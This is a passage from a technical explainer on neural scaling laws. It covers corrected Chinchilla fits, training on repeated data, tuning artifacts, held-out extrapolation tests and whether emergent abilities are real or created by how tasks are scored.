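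Rounding caused much of the misfit. The paper gave the data exponent as 0.28, but the team's own estimate was 0.2849, and the rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller value met the program's stopping condition too soon.

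The early stop also explains an implausibly narrow confidence interval. The paper put the exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Intervals narrow with the square root of the number of runs, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that one this narrow would take about 600,000 runs. Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. The refit gave 0.51 with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, which agrees with the other two methods. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later decoded 115 runs from a plot that shows loss on an axis, and found an interval 0.045 wide around 0.50. It also reproduced the narrow interval another way, by starting every resampled fit from the same already-fitted solution.

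The corrected formula is L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366. Both it and the original describe the runs in the middle of the data reasonably well, but the corrected formula places the change in bottleneck at a model size 9 to 24 times larger. For 1 trillion tokens, the size at which the two penalties are equal rises from 7 billion to about 62 billion parameters. For 100 trillion tokens, it rises from 330 billion to about 7.9 trillion. The corrected sizes are rough, because the 2085 has a standard error of 1,293.

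### Running out of fresh text

Some slope changes are real, including one caused by a shortage of fresh training text. Developers who have used all their text can continue training only by repeating it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and for up to 1,500 epochs (full passes through the data). A few repeats raised the loss very little. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens.

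Their fit replaces the number of training tokens with a smaller, effective number:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs are then equivalent to training on 3.7U fresh tokens, 16 epochs to 10.5U, and 64 epochs to 15.8U, and further repeats can never raise the total above 16U. The loss curve therefore bends gradually towards a limit that depends on the amount of unique text.

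More recent experiments found that repetition can do active harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs, and compared each with runs of the same model on fresh data. In about a quarter of the cases they could check, the model that repeated its data ended with a higher loss than the same model after a single epoch. The formula for D′ cannot describe this, because it never gives a repeat a negative value. Chai and Xiong instead add a cost that grows almost in proportion to

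z = (R − 1)·N/U

where R now counts all epochs and N all parameters. The cost rises with every extra epoch and with every extra parameter per unique token.

Their fit predicts that beyond a certain amount of compute, training a larger model or adding epochs on the same text makes the loss worse. With 0.5 billion unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, which takes about 2.6×10^18 FLOP. With 1 billion unique tokens, it is lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, or about 10^19 FLOP. Doubling the unique text thus raises the compute at the turning point nearly fourfold.

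A developer can count unique tokens before training, but where the reversal will occur is still uncertain. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got their lowest loss with 20 to 60 times the epochs and parameters of the best single-epoch run, far past the point where the newer fit predicts harm. The training recipe may explain some of this difference, and Muennighoff's team expected that suitable regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) could prevent the harm altogether. The order of the text also affects the loss. When Chai and Xiong kept all the counts the same but repeated each block of text several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats over the run, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

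### Methods whose advantage grows with compute

A new training method makes the curve steeper, instead of only shifting it, if it saves a larger share of compute in larger runs. Researchers call such methods scale-dependent. If the factor saved grows as C^k, then C operations with the new method reach the same loss as C^(1+k) with the old one, and the exponent of the excess loss rises from α to α·(1 + k).

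*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. That corresponds to a k of about 0.11, which would raise an exponent of 0.15 to 0.167. Over the next tenfold increase in compute, the steeper slope would lower the excess loss by an extra 4%, or about 0.02 nats in the earlier worked example. The slope change would therefore be hard to measure over one order of magnitude, even though the savings grow substantially over five.

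Porian and colleagues measured a real slope change. Lowering the learning rate during a run helped more as compute grew, and it appeared to make the loss fall faster with compute. Their other corrections, shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser, each lowered the loss of the smallest runs by up to 0.5 nats but barely helped the largest. A developer who adopted all these changes together would have steepened part of the curve and flattened another part.

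Small tests can miss an advantage that appears only under certain conditions. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older design for language models, matched Transformers, the standard design, on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. A comparison on short passages would have shown little difference.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared benchmark scores because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text. Better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold, and better models raised it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han doubt that this ratio holds for large models. Careful filtering helps a small model more, because it has little capacity to spare for poor text, and strict filtering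 would leave so little text that a large model would have to repeat it. Many changes to model design also mainly make very large runs possible or stable, and small runs don't measure that benefit.

A developer can distinguish a steeper slope from a one-time jump by training the new method at two budgets. In another of Davidson's hypothetical examples, a company's old method would need 10^26 FLOP to match its new method at 3×10^25, a 3.3-fold saving. At 10^25 FLOP, the saving is 2.5-fold. If real measurements differed by that much, the slope would have changed.

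### How small the runs can be

To measure slopes with little compute, a developer needs to know how small a model can be and still follow the scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on one GPU. They used models of 67 and 134 million parameters to check the method and reserved a 268-million-parameter model for the final test.

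The result depended mostly on tuning. At each scale, the team tried random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. They then fitted the law to the best run from each scale. With 4 combinations per scale, no law was visible. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably, and with 64 the law was clear but imprecise. They needed 256 combinations per scale for an accurate law.

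Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With 4 random tries, a developer has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the small model and a 73% chance with the large one. So few tries will usually make the small model, but not the large one, look worse than it should. With 64 tries, the small model's chance rises above 99%.

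Other choices mattered less. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error on the test model, and lowering the learning rate over each run cut it by 98%. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. This need not contradict Pearce and Song, because the two studies judged different things. Lourie and colleagues judged each law by how well it predicted loss, and a formula can predict loss well over a limited range while implying the wrong exponent for the best model size.

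Even well-tuned small runs support only short extrapolations. The laws held for roughly a tenfold increase in model size, but independent samples of 128 runs per scale gave widely different values for the loss floor, and the predictions diverged at larger sizes. The same uncertainty affected a comparison of two Transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they place the layers that stabilise the model's internal signals. Pre-norm did better over the range tested. The fits predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake it if each design had its own floor, but not if both shared one. The forecast of a crossover therefore depended on an assumption about the floor, and there were no runs at the scales where the crossover was predicted.

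### How an untuned run imitates a break

Poor tuning can make loss appear to be approaching a plateau. In the earlier worked example, L = 1.7 + 1.3·x^(-0.15), suppose that poor settings add 0.20 nats to the loss at x = 1, and that this penalty shrinks to a quarter of its size with every tenfold increase in compute. An analyst then fits a power law with a floor to the first three runs.

| Compute x | Loss with good tuning | Measured loss | Fit to the first three runs |
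|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| 10,000 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 2.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.99 |

The curve passes exactly through all three runs, but its floor is 1.94 instead of 1.70, so the analyst would forecast that progress is about to level off. When the larger runs reach a lower loss than forecast, the analyst might report an unexpected acceleration, although neither the leveling off nor the acceleration is real. The penalty of 0.20 nats is modest compared with the improvements of up to 0.5 nats that Porian and colleagues got from single corrections at small scale. The smallest runs are thus the hardest to tune, and they strongly influence the slope because they lie at the end of the fitted range.

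A developer may also make the reverse mistake, tuning the small runs thoroughly but trying only one or two settings on the large ones. That would make the large models look worse than they are and flatten the curve. This mistake is less likely to matter, since large models tolerate a wider range of settings.

Retuning is the most direct check on a suspected break. Better settings can only lower the loss, and if poor tuning caused the break, a wider search at the affected scales should shrink it. In Porian's experiments, a power law with a floor extrapolated well only after the team had tuned every model size. The team then trained a 901-million-parameter model with 8×10^19 FLOP, and its loss of 2.943 lay on the predicted trend.

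Both Porian and colleagues and Lourie and colleagues treat a missing or irregular scaling law as a sign of poor tuning. That is sensible for a developer who wants good settings but risky for a researcher looking for breaks, who could miss a real change of slope by tuning whichever runs spoil the curve until it looks smooth. Before seeing the curve, the researcher therefore has to decide how thoroughly to search for settings at each scale, with the widest search for the smallest models.

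## Tests that predict larger runs from smaller ones

Careful tuning gives a developer a reliable slope for small runs, but only larger runs can show whether that slope continues. In a held-out test, the analyst fits a curve to only the smaller runs, then compares its predictions with the results of the larger ones. Researchers often score the error by taking the difference between the log of the prediction and the log of the result for each larger run, squaring the differences, averaging them and taking the square root. A score of 0.02 means the predictions typically miss by about 2%. On this scale, predicting an error rate of 11% when the truth is 10% counts the same as predicting 44% when the truth is 40%.

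The analyst also has to choose which runs count as small. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that a fitted relation between loss and compute depends on the compute range and on which training curves the analyst includes. In a fair test, the analyst therefore fixes both before anyone looks at the hidden runs.

A test can show whether a curve predicts breaks only if a break lies beyond the largest fitted run. If the slope does not change in the hidden range, a curve that continues the old trend will also score well.

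### GPT-4's predicted loss

The best-known success is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which was not in the training data, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the predicted value. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the models, including GPT-4, covered about ten orders of magnitude of compute, so the small runs spanned about six and the prediction extrapolated across the other four.

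Over such a distance, a large break would usually be obvious. In the earlier example, L = 1.7 + 1.3·x^(-0.15), suppose the largest small run is at x = 1 and the big run is at x = 10,000. If the exponent dropped to 0.10 just after x = 1, the final loss would be 2.22 instead of 2.03. If it dropped at x = 1,000, the final loss would be only 0.04 nats above the forecast, which is much easier to miss. OpenAI's result therefore makes a large break early in the gap very unlikely, but is weaker evidence against one near the end.

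The prediction was an achievement, but it did not test whether anyone can forecast a break, because the loss continued to follow the old curve.

OpenAI also recorded predictions for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were accurate for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method needs problems that even the small models solve occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate, and this excludes the problems where a sudden gain would be most surprising.

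### The broken law on a shared benchmark

Caballero and colleagues tested their broken law, which can change slope, on scaling data released by Alabdulmohsin's team. For each task, they fitted the curve to results from smaller training datasets and predicted results from larger ones. The 72 image tasks combine six pretrained models, four image collections, and 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per category. The 20 language tasks cover question answering, translation and ordinary pretraining loss.

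The broken law had the lowest error on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the next-best curves. Its advantage varied widely. For one image model on ImageNet, a standard image collection, the error was about 14% for a plain power law, 3% for the curve with a floor and a chance level, and 0.5% for the broken law. For the loss of a 262-million-parameter language model, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.08% and 0.09%. On several tasks from Caltech101, a smaller image collection, the broken law had errors of 15 to 20%, and a plain power law did better.

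These percentages combine tasks whose break lay among the fitted points with tasks whose break lay beyond them. The fitting method suggests that few, if any, of the wins required predicting an unseen break. Nearly all the fits contain one break, and the program estimates its position from the smaller datasets. To choose the number of breaks, Caballero's team suggests setting aside the largest of the fitted points and keeping the number that predicts them best. This procedure can find a break only if it already affects the fitted points.

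The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well a curve continues a bend that has begun. Continuing a bend is useful, and the broken law did so in one set of image experiments, where it accurately predicted ImageNet errors at dataset sizes ten times larger than any used to fit it.

### Four-digit addition

The four-digit addition experiment described earlier is a more direct test, because its curve has a known break at about 415 training examples. Researchers had often cited arithmetic as a skill that appears unpredictably. Caballero's team trained single-layer transformers on sets of 144 to 1,008 examples.

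Even after averaging more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size, the team could extrapolate accurately only when the fitted points extended to at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the size at the break. The largest dataset had 1,008 examples, so the successful prediction reached at most 1.4 times the largest fitted size.

The requirement fell from 720 to about 415 examples when the points were simulated from the fitted curve without noise. Noise therefore accounts for the difference, and the remaining requirement is due to the sharpness of the break.

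An analyst who stopped at 300 examples would thus have had no warning that the slope would steepen, even with perfect measurements, although the break came with less than 40% more examples. Developers of large models are in a worse position because they cannot train a thousand copies of each model to average out the noise.

Caballero and colleagues drew three conclusions about breaks that are sufficiently sharp:

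- The fit must include runs above some minimum scale to extrapolate perfectly, however many runs the analyst averages.
- If another break lies far enough beyond the largest fitted run, no current method can extrapolate past it.
- If a break lies far enough below the largest fitted run, results from before it are often useless for improving the extrapolation.

A long record of small runs can therefore be less informative than it looks. If a sharp break came near the end, only one of six orders of magnitude of data may be relevant. In such cases, the team suggests dropping the older points and checking that choice on the largest runs used in the fit.

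### Fits with several inputs

The unified law lets model size, data and training steps vary together. In tests by Caballero and colleagues, it extrapolated best on 61% of 23 image tasks and 89% of nine language tasks. Simplified versions of the same law came second, with 22% of the image tasks and 11% of the language tasks. Neither the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues nor the one that Muennighoff's team built for repeated data was best on any task. When the researchers extrapolated the loss in Hoffmann's runs, the error was 1.7% with Hoffmann's formula and 0.4% with the unified law.

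The full law builds in more assumptions than the simplified versions about how the inputs combine. For example, it adds the limits imposed by model size and data instead of multiplying them. Extra flexibility cannot explain its advantage, since all the versions can match the same surfaces if they have enough breaks. The right assumptions help most where there are no measurements to correct a wrong curve.

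They did not remove the need, described earlier, for runs near each break. On the artificial task that showed this, in which 4 of 40 input bits determine the answer, a few fitted points were enough for an accurate extrapolation, and the law could extrapolate ten times further in several inputs at once. For a developer with a limited budget, where the runs are placed may therefore matter more than how many there are.

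### Predictors trained on past runs

A fixed formula uses data only from the run being predicted, but other models' training curves might show how accuracy usually changes later in training. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict those changes. They used 144 public training runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and recorded accuracy on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the accuracy scores from the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities that the language model gave to individual tokens, and predicts accuracy over the remaining 80%.

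Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, which are S-shaped fits that convert loss into accuracy. The logistic fits used the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have, but they lacked the new run's early accuracy, which the first method had. Another predictor also had the early accuracy but was trained on artificial learning curves, and it did only about as well as the logistic fits. Training on data from real language models therefore seems to explain much of the improvement.

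The network also did better than the broken law on most tasks. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage, its average error was 0.5 points, compared with 2.9 for the broken law. The gap was especially wide for unfamiliar models, including some with up to 12 billion parameters. The logistic and broken laws had errors about four times as large on these models as on new runs of familiar ones. The network's uncertainty estimates were also reasonable, as ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%.

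This approach could, in principle, get around the limit in the addition experiment. If accuracy on a task usually starts to rise at a certain stage, a predictor could learn that from earlier models and forecast the rise before the current run shows any sign of it. Hu and colleagues did not test this separately, since their scores combine tasks that changed slope with tasks that did not. They also predicted later stages of the same run, up to five times the compute already observed, rather than the results of a larger model. At the frontier, such a predictor would have no earlier runs to learn from at the scales that matter.

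### Robotics models up to 8 billion parameters

In a test in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a different formula was the most accurate of the fixed ones. The paper's models predict how a series of movements will change a robot's camera view, represented as numerical features. The team trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and recorded the lowest prediction error across model sizes at each compute budget. They then fitted four curves to the results from models with up to 2 billion parameters and tested how well each curve predicted the results from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

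| Curve | Held-out error on real robot data (thousandths) | Held-out error on simulated data (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with floor | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Second-order power law | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken law, one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified law, one break | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The exponent in the second-order power law, L = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C), changes steadily with the logarithm of compute. In the fit to real robot data, the slope of the excess loss rises from 0.22 at 10^20 FLOP to 0.43 at 10^22. The total loss still levels off sooner than under the ordinary power law with a floor, because the fitted floor is higher (0.218 instead of 0.182). At the largest budget, 9.5×10^22 FLOP, the slope of the total loss is about 0.013, compared with 0.025 under the ordinary law.

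The larger models therefore supported a forecast that returns would shrink faster than the usual curve implied. Few tests in this section come closer to a successful slope forecast, but this one concerned gradual curvature that the smaller models already showed, not a break. The team also chose the second-order law because it did best on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so an independent test of that choice would require the next larger model.

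The forecast of a plateau also applied only to the original training method. Zholus and colleagues later changed the final phase of training so that models practised predicting ten steps ahead instead of two, and added higher-resolution images. The new method lowered the fitted floor and was more compute-efficient than the original above about 10^21 FLOP. Even then, no model trained with less than about 10^22 FLOP succeeded at pushing an object towards a target, although the prediction error had followed a smooth curve.

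### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

Developers now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. The usual measure is the pass rate on problems left out of training. It cannot exceed 1, so the curve has to level off somewhere. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a sigmoid:

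R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how quickly the model improves.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the team fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training and predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict up to 45,000, and in a series of smaller comparisons they used the first 8,000 to predict up to 16,000. The results followed the predicted curves closely, but the furthest extrapolation reached only 2.8 times the compute used for the fit.

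The bend was also well under way by the end of the fitted range. The fitted constants for the 8-billion-parameter run were about 10,900 GPU-hours for C_mid and 1.70 for B. With these constants, the model had made about 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and about 98% by 100,000. Predicting the last part of a plateau is much easier than predicting from 5,000 GPU-hours that a plateau would come.

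The choice of curve still mattered a great deal. Khatri and colleagues fitted the same run over several ranges and compared the ceilings:

| GPU-hours in the fit | Ceiling from sigmoid | Ceiling from power law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50,000 | 0.645 | – |
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 0.74 |
| 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 | – |

The actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65. At high compute the sigmoid behaves like a power law that approaches a ceiling, so the two curves differ mainly early in training. The power law cannot represent the slow start, and it gave the right ceiling only when the team fitted it to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

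The sigmoid's ceilings across the four ranges differ by less than the error margin of 0.02, which the team estimated by repeating a smaller run three times. The starting point of the fit therefore hardly affects the ceiling. But all four ranges extend to at least 50,000 GPU-hours, so the comparison doesn't show how early in this run an analyst could have predicted the ceiling.

Such predictions are more reliable for some mixes of training problems and some test subjects than for others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* when they fitted sigmoid curves and straight lines against the logarithm of compute and checked them against results from later in training. Performance outside the training subject was also hard to predict. After a Qwen model and a Gemma model were trained on the same mathematics problems, their performance moved in opposite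 directions on many other tasks.

Even an accurate estimate of the ceiling applies only to one training recipe. When Khatri's team used more precise arithmetic in the last layer of one setup, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. In another setup, allowing answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. A developer who compared the two answer lengths only early in training would have chosen the one with the lower ceiling.

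The predictions also cover only recipes that remain stable. The team's original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one based on DeepSeek's published method did so after about 6,000. The sigmoid can only rise towards its ceiling, so it could not have predicted either failure. At the batch size used in most experiments, training typically became unstable when 10 to 15% of answers were cut off for exceeding the length limit. With the team's final recipe, that share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training on the 8-billion-parameter model. Developers can therefore monitor the share of truncated answers for warning of a break that the fitted curve cannot represent.

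## Smooth and sudden gains on individual tasks

Most of the forecasts tested so far were of averages, such as the loss over all text or the pass rate over many problems, but forecasters often want to know when models will be able to do a particular task. The score on a single task can stay near chance over a wide range of scales and then rise quickly, which researchers call emergence. Whether forecasters can predict the rise depends partly on whether it reflects a change in the models or only how researchers score the answers.

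### The case for emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples of emergent abilities, which it defines as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones do not. It concludes that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then far above zero at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10^23 FLOP.

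Developers have already misread flat scores. GPT-3, trained with about 3×10^23 FLOP, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5×10^24 FLOP, later scored above chance without that redesign.

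Wei and colleagues cautioned that their own examples might reflect how the tasks were scored, since gradual improvement can look like a jump when a score gives no credit for partly correct answers. In six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were near chance. They did not think scoring fully explained emergence, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to score.

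### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned this doubt into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer has n tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the score counts only answers with no mistakes. If the errors are independent, the exact-match score is p^n. For a 20-token answer, a per-token accuracy of 0.90 gives 12% exact matches, 0.95 gives 36% and 0.99 gives 82%. The average number of wrong tokens per answer falls from 2 to 1 to 0.2.

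The next table assumes that the loss on each answer token follows an exact power law, halving with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute x | Loss per token (nats) | Per-token accuracy | Wrong tokens out of 20 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 11.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 3.6 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 1.0 | 37% |
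| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 0.5 | 61% |

The exact-match score rises from under 2% to 37% within two orders of magnitude, even though the loss has no break. On a test with 100 questions, the models in the first two rows would very probably score zero and seem unable to do the task.

A forecaster can undo this effect by taking the negative logarithm of the exact-match score. The result is 20 times the loss per token, so it follows the same power law. Anyone who can measure the tiny early scores can therefore extrapolate it along a straight line on log-log axes.

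Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact matching, the scores jumped when answers were four or five digits long. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, roughly the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact matching. The team also deliberately chose a score that made simple image networks appear to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct pictures.

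They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks in which other researchers had marked emergent abilities by hand. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That share depends on how many tasks use each score, so the rescored arithmetic answers are better evidence.

### Jumps that remain under a smooth score

Changing how a task is scored does not remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 datasets against pretraining loss instead of size or compute, and found that models with the same loss got about the same score whatever their size.

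This helps explain why the compute needed for a jump varies so much between model families. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because its developers trained it on more text and filtered that text better.

On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

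The GSM8K results might still be an effect of scoring, because each answer is marked either right or wrong. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du's team replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can improve by any amount. This probability also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) likewise found a delayed rise in a probability-based score on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

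The two sides disagree about the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. Schaeffer's team found that LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared under this score. Du and colleagues reply that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. On a four-option test, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. They calculate that on the tasks Schaeffer's team plotted, only the largest LaMDA model did better than giving every option the same probability. For this calculation, they had to guess from the plotted values how Schaeffer's team scaled the score.

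Most of the evidence is compatible. Schaeffer's experiments show that all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump, and did so in GPT-3's arithmetic results. Du's experiments show that scores on some exams have a flat stretch that remains under a smoother metric, which counts against the broader claim that emergence is always a mirage. For a forecaster, the two cases differ in whether small models show early signs of improvement. In arithmetic, small models already succeed occasionally, and their success rate rises with scale. On MMLU, models with loss above the threshold show no progress in either accuracy or the probability they assign to the right option.

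Developers who knew the loss threshold could still forecast the jump, because they can predict the loss. In the earlier worked example, L = 1.7 + 1.3·x^(-0.15), the loss reaches 2.2 when compute is about 580 times the starting budget. But the loss curve is so shallow that a small change in the threshold greatly changes the forecast. With a threshold of 2.3, the jump would come at about 170 times the starting budget, and with one of 2.1, at about 2,600 times. Du's team could locate the threshold only by training models that had crossed it, and its value does not apply to models trained on different text.

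### Counting rare successes

When small models succeed occasionally, researchers can try to measure how often. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They kept the original score because they wanted to predict the result users care about, such as whether a program works. For each question, they sampled answers until the model had passed once or twice, then divided the number of passes by the number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, they could detect success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

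They fitted these rates with

pass rate = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters. This is the same relation as in the 20-token example, with model size in place of compute. The team trained two series of models on different text, used those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to fit the curves, and predicted the pass rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it.

| Task | Actual pass rate | Predicted with one curve for the whole test | Predicted with a curve for each question |
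|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Separate curves usually helped because a model can master the easy questions while it still fails almost all the hard ones. For questions with too few passes to fit a curve, the team used the loss on the correct answer instead. Three of the four predictions made this way were within 3% of the actual rate. The prediction for Emoji Movie, a well-known example of emergence that asks for a film title based on a row of emojis, was 19% too high.

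The test covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, since training text grew in proportion, about 2.6 times the compute. Its pass rates were still 6% or lower, so the predictions covered the start of the rise but not the steep part.

Hu, Liu and colleagues used the same method to find some real changes of slope. They tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, α increased with model size, so a curve fitted to the smallest models would have given too low a forecast. On the other three, some small models never passed in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge.

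Hu and Liu's team proved that tasks with several steps should produce the opposite curvature if each step follows the formula, because the easy steps drive the early gains and the hardest step eventually limits progress. This counts against some researchers' suggestion that such tasks cause emergence. The team prefers the explanation that a model contains two mechanisms for the same task, and the one that improves faster with size eventually takes over. A curve based on this idea fitted the results well, but the team had only 20 questions per task and did not use the curve to predict a larger model's results.

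The method also needs tasks on which guessing almost never succeeds. On a four-option test such as MMLU, a random answer is right 25% of the time, which hides any tiny improvement. Counting rare successes therefore cannot provide a warning on MMLU, and a smoother score does not help there either.

### Bringing the jump forward

Fine-tuning, which is brief further training on examples of the task, can provide a signal from models that still score at chance. Snell and colleagues found that it makes the jump appear in weaker models, and that using more examples shifts the jump to still weaker ones. They measured this shift and extrapolated from it to estimate where the jump occurs when a model sees only a few examples in its prompt.

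They described each jump with a hinge fit:

accuracy = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the level before the jump, and A is the rate of improvement after it. E is the loss at which the jump begins. It depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k·(log D)^a + C

The team estimated all the constants together, then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. Checkpoints saved during one training run worked as well as separate models with the same loss, so the team didn't need to train a new model for every data point.

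Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of public models from before the jump to predict its position on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical. The predictions were accurate to within 0.1 nats on all four tasks. In some cases, the most advanced checkpoint in the fit had used a quarter of the compute needed to reach the jump.

A small error in loss, such as 0.1 nats, can be a large error in compute. In the worked example, changing the threshold of 2.2 by 0.1 nats moved the jump by a factor of 3.4 or 4.4 in compute, about as much as the fourfold lead. Many of Snell's errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats. A more basic limitation is that the researchers chose four tasks on which they knew larger models had made the jump, so their results do not show how often the method would predict a jump that never comes. The method also forecasts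 the point at which a score will rise above chance, but not how quickly it will rise after that.

### Wrong answers and scores that fall

A multiple-choice score can behave irregularly even when the model steadily gets better at producing the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace this to the incorrect answer choices. The model has to rank the right answer above a few specific wrong ones, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of those wrong answers too.

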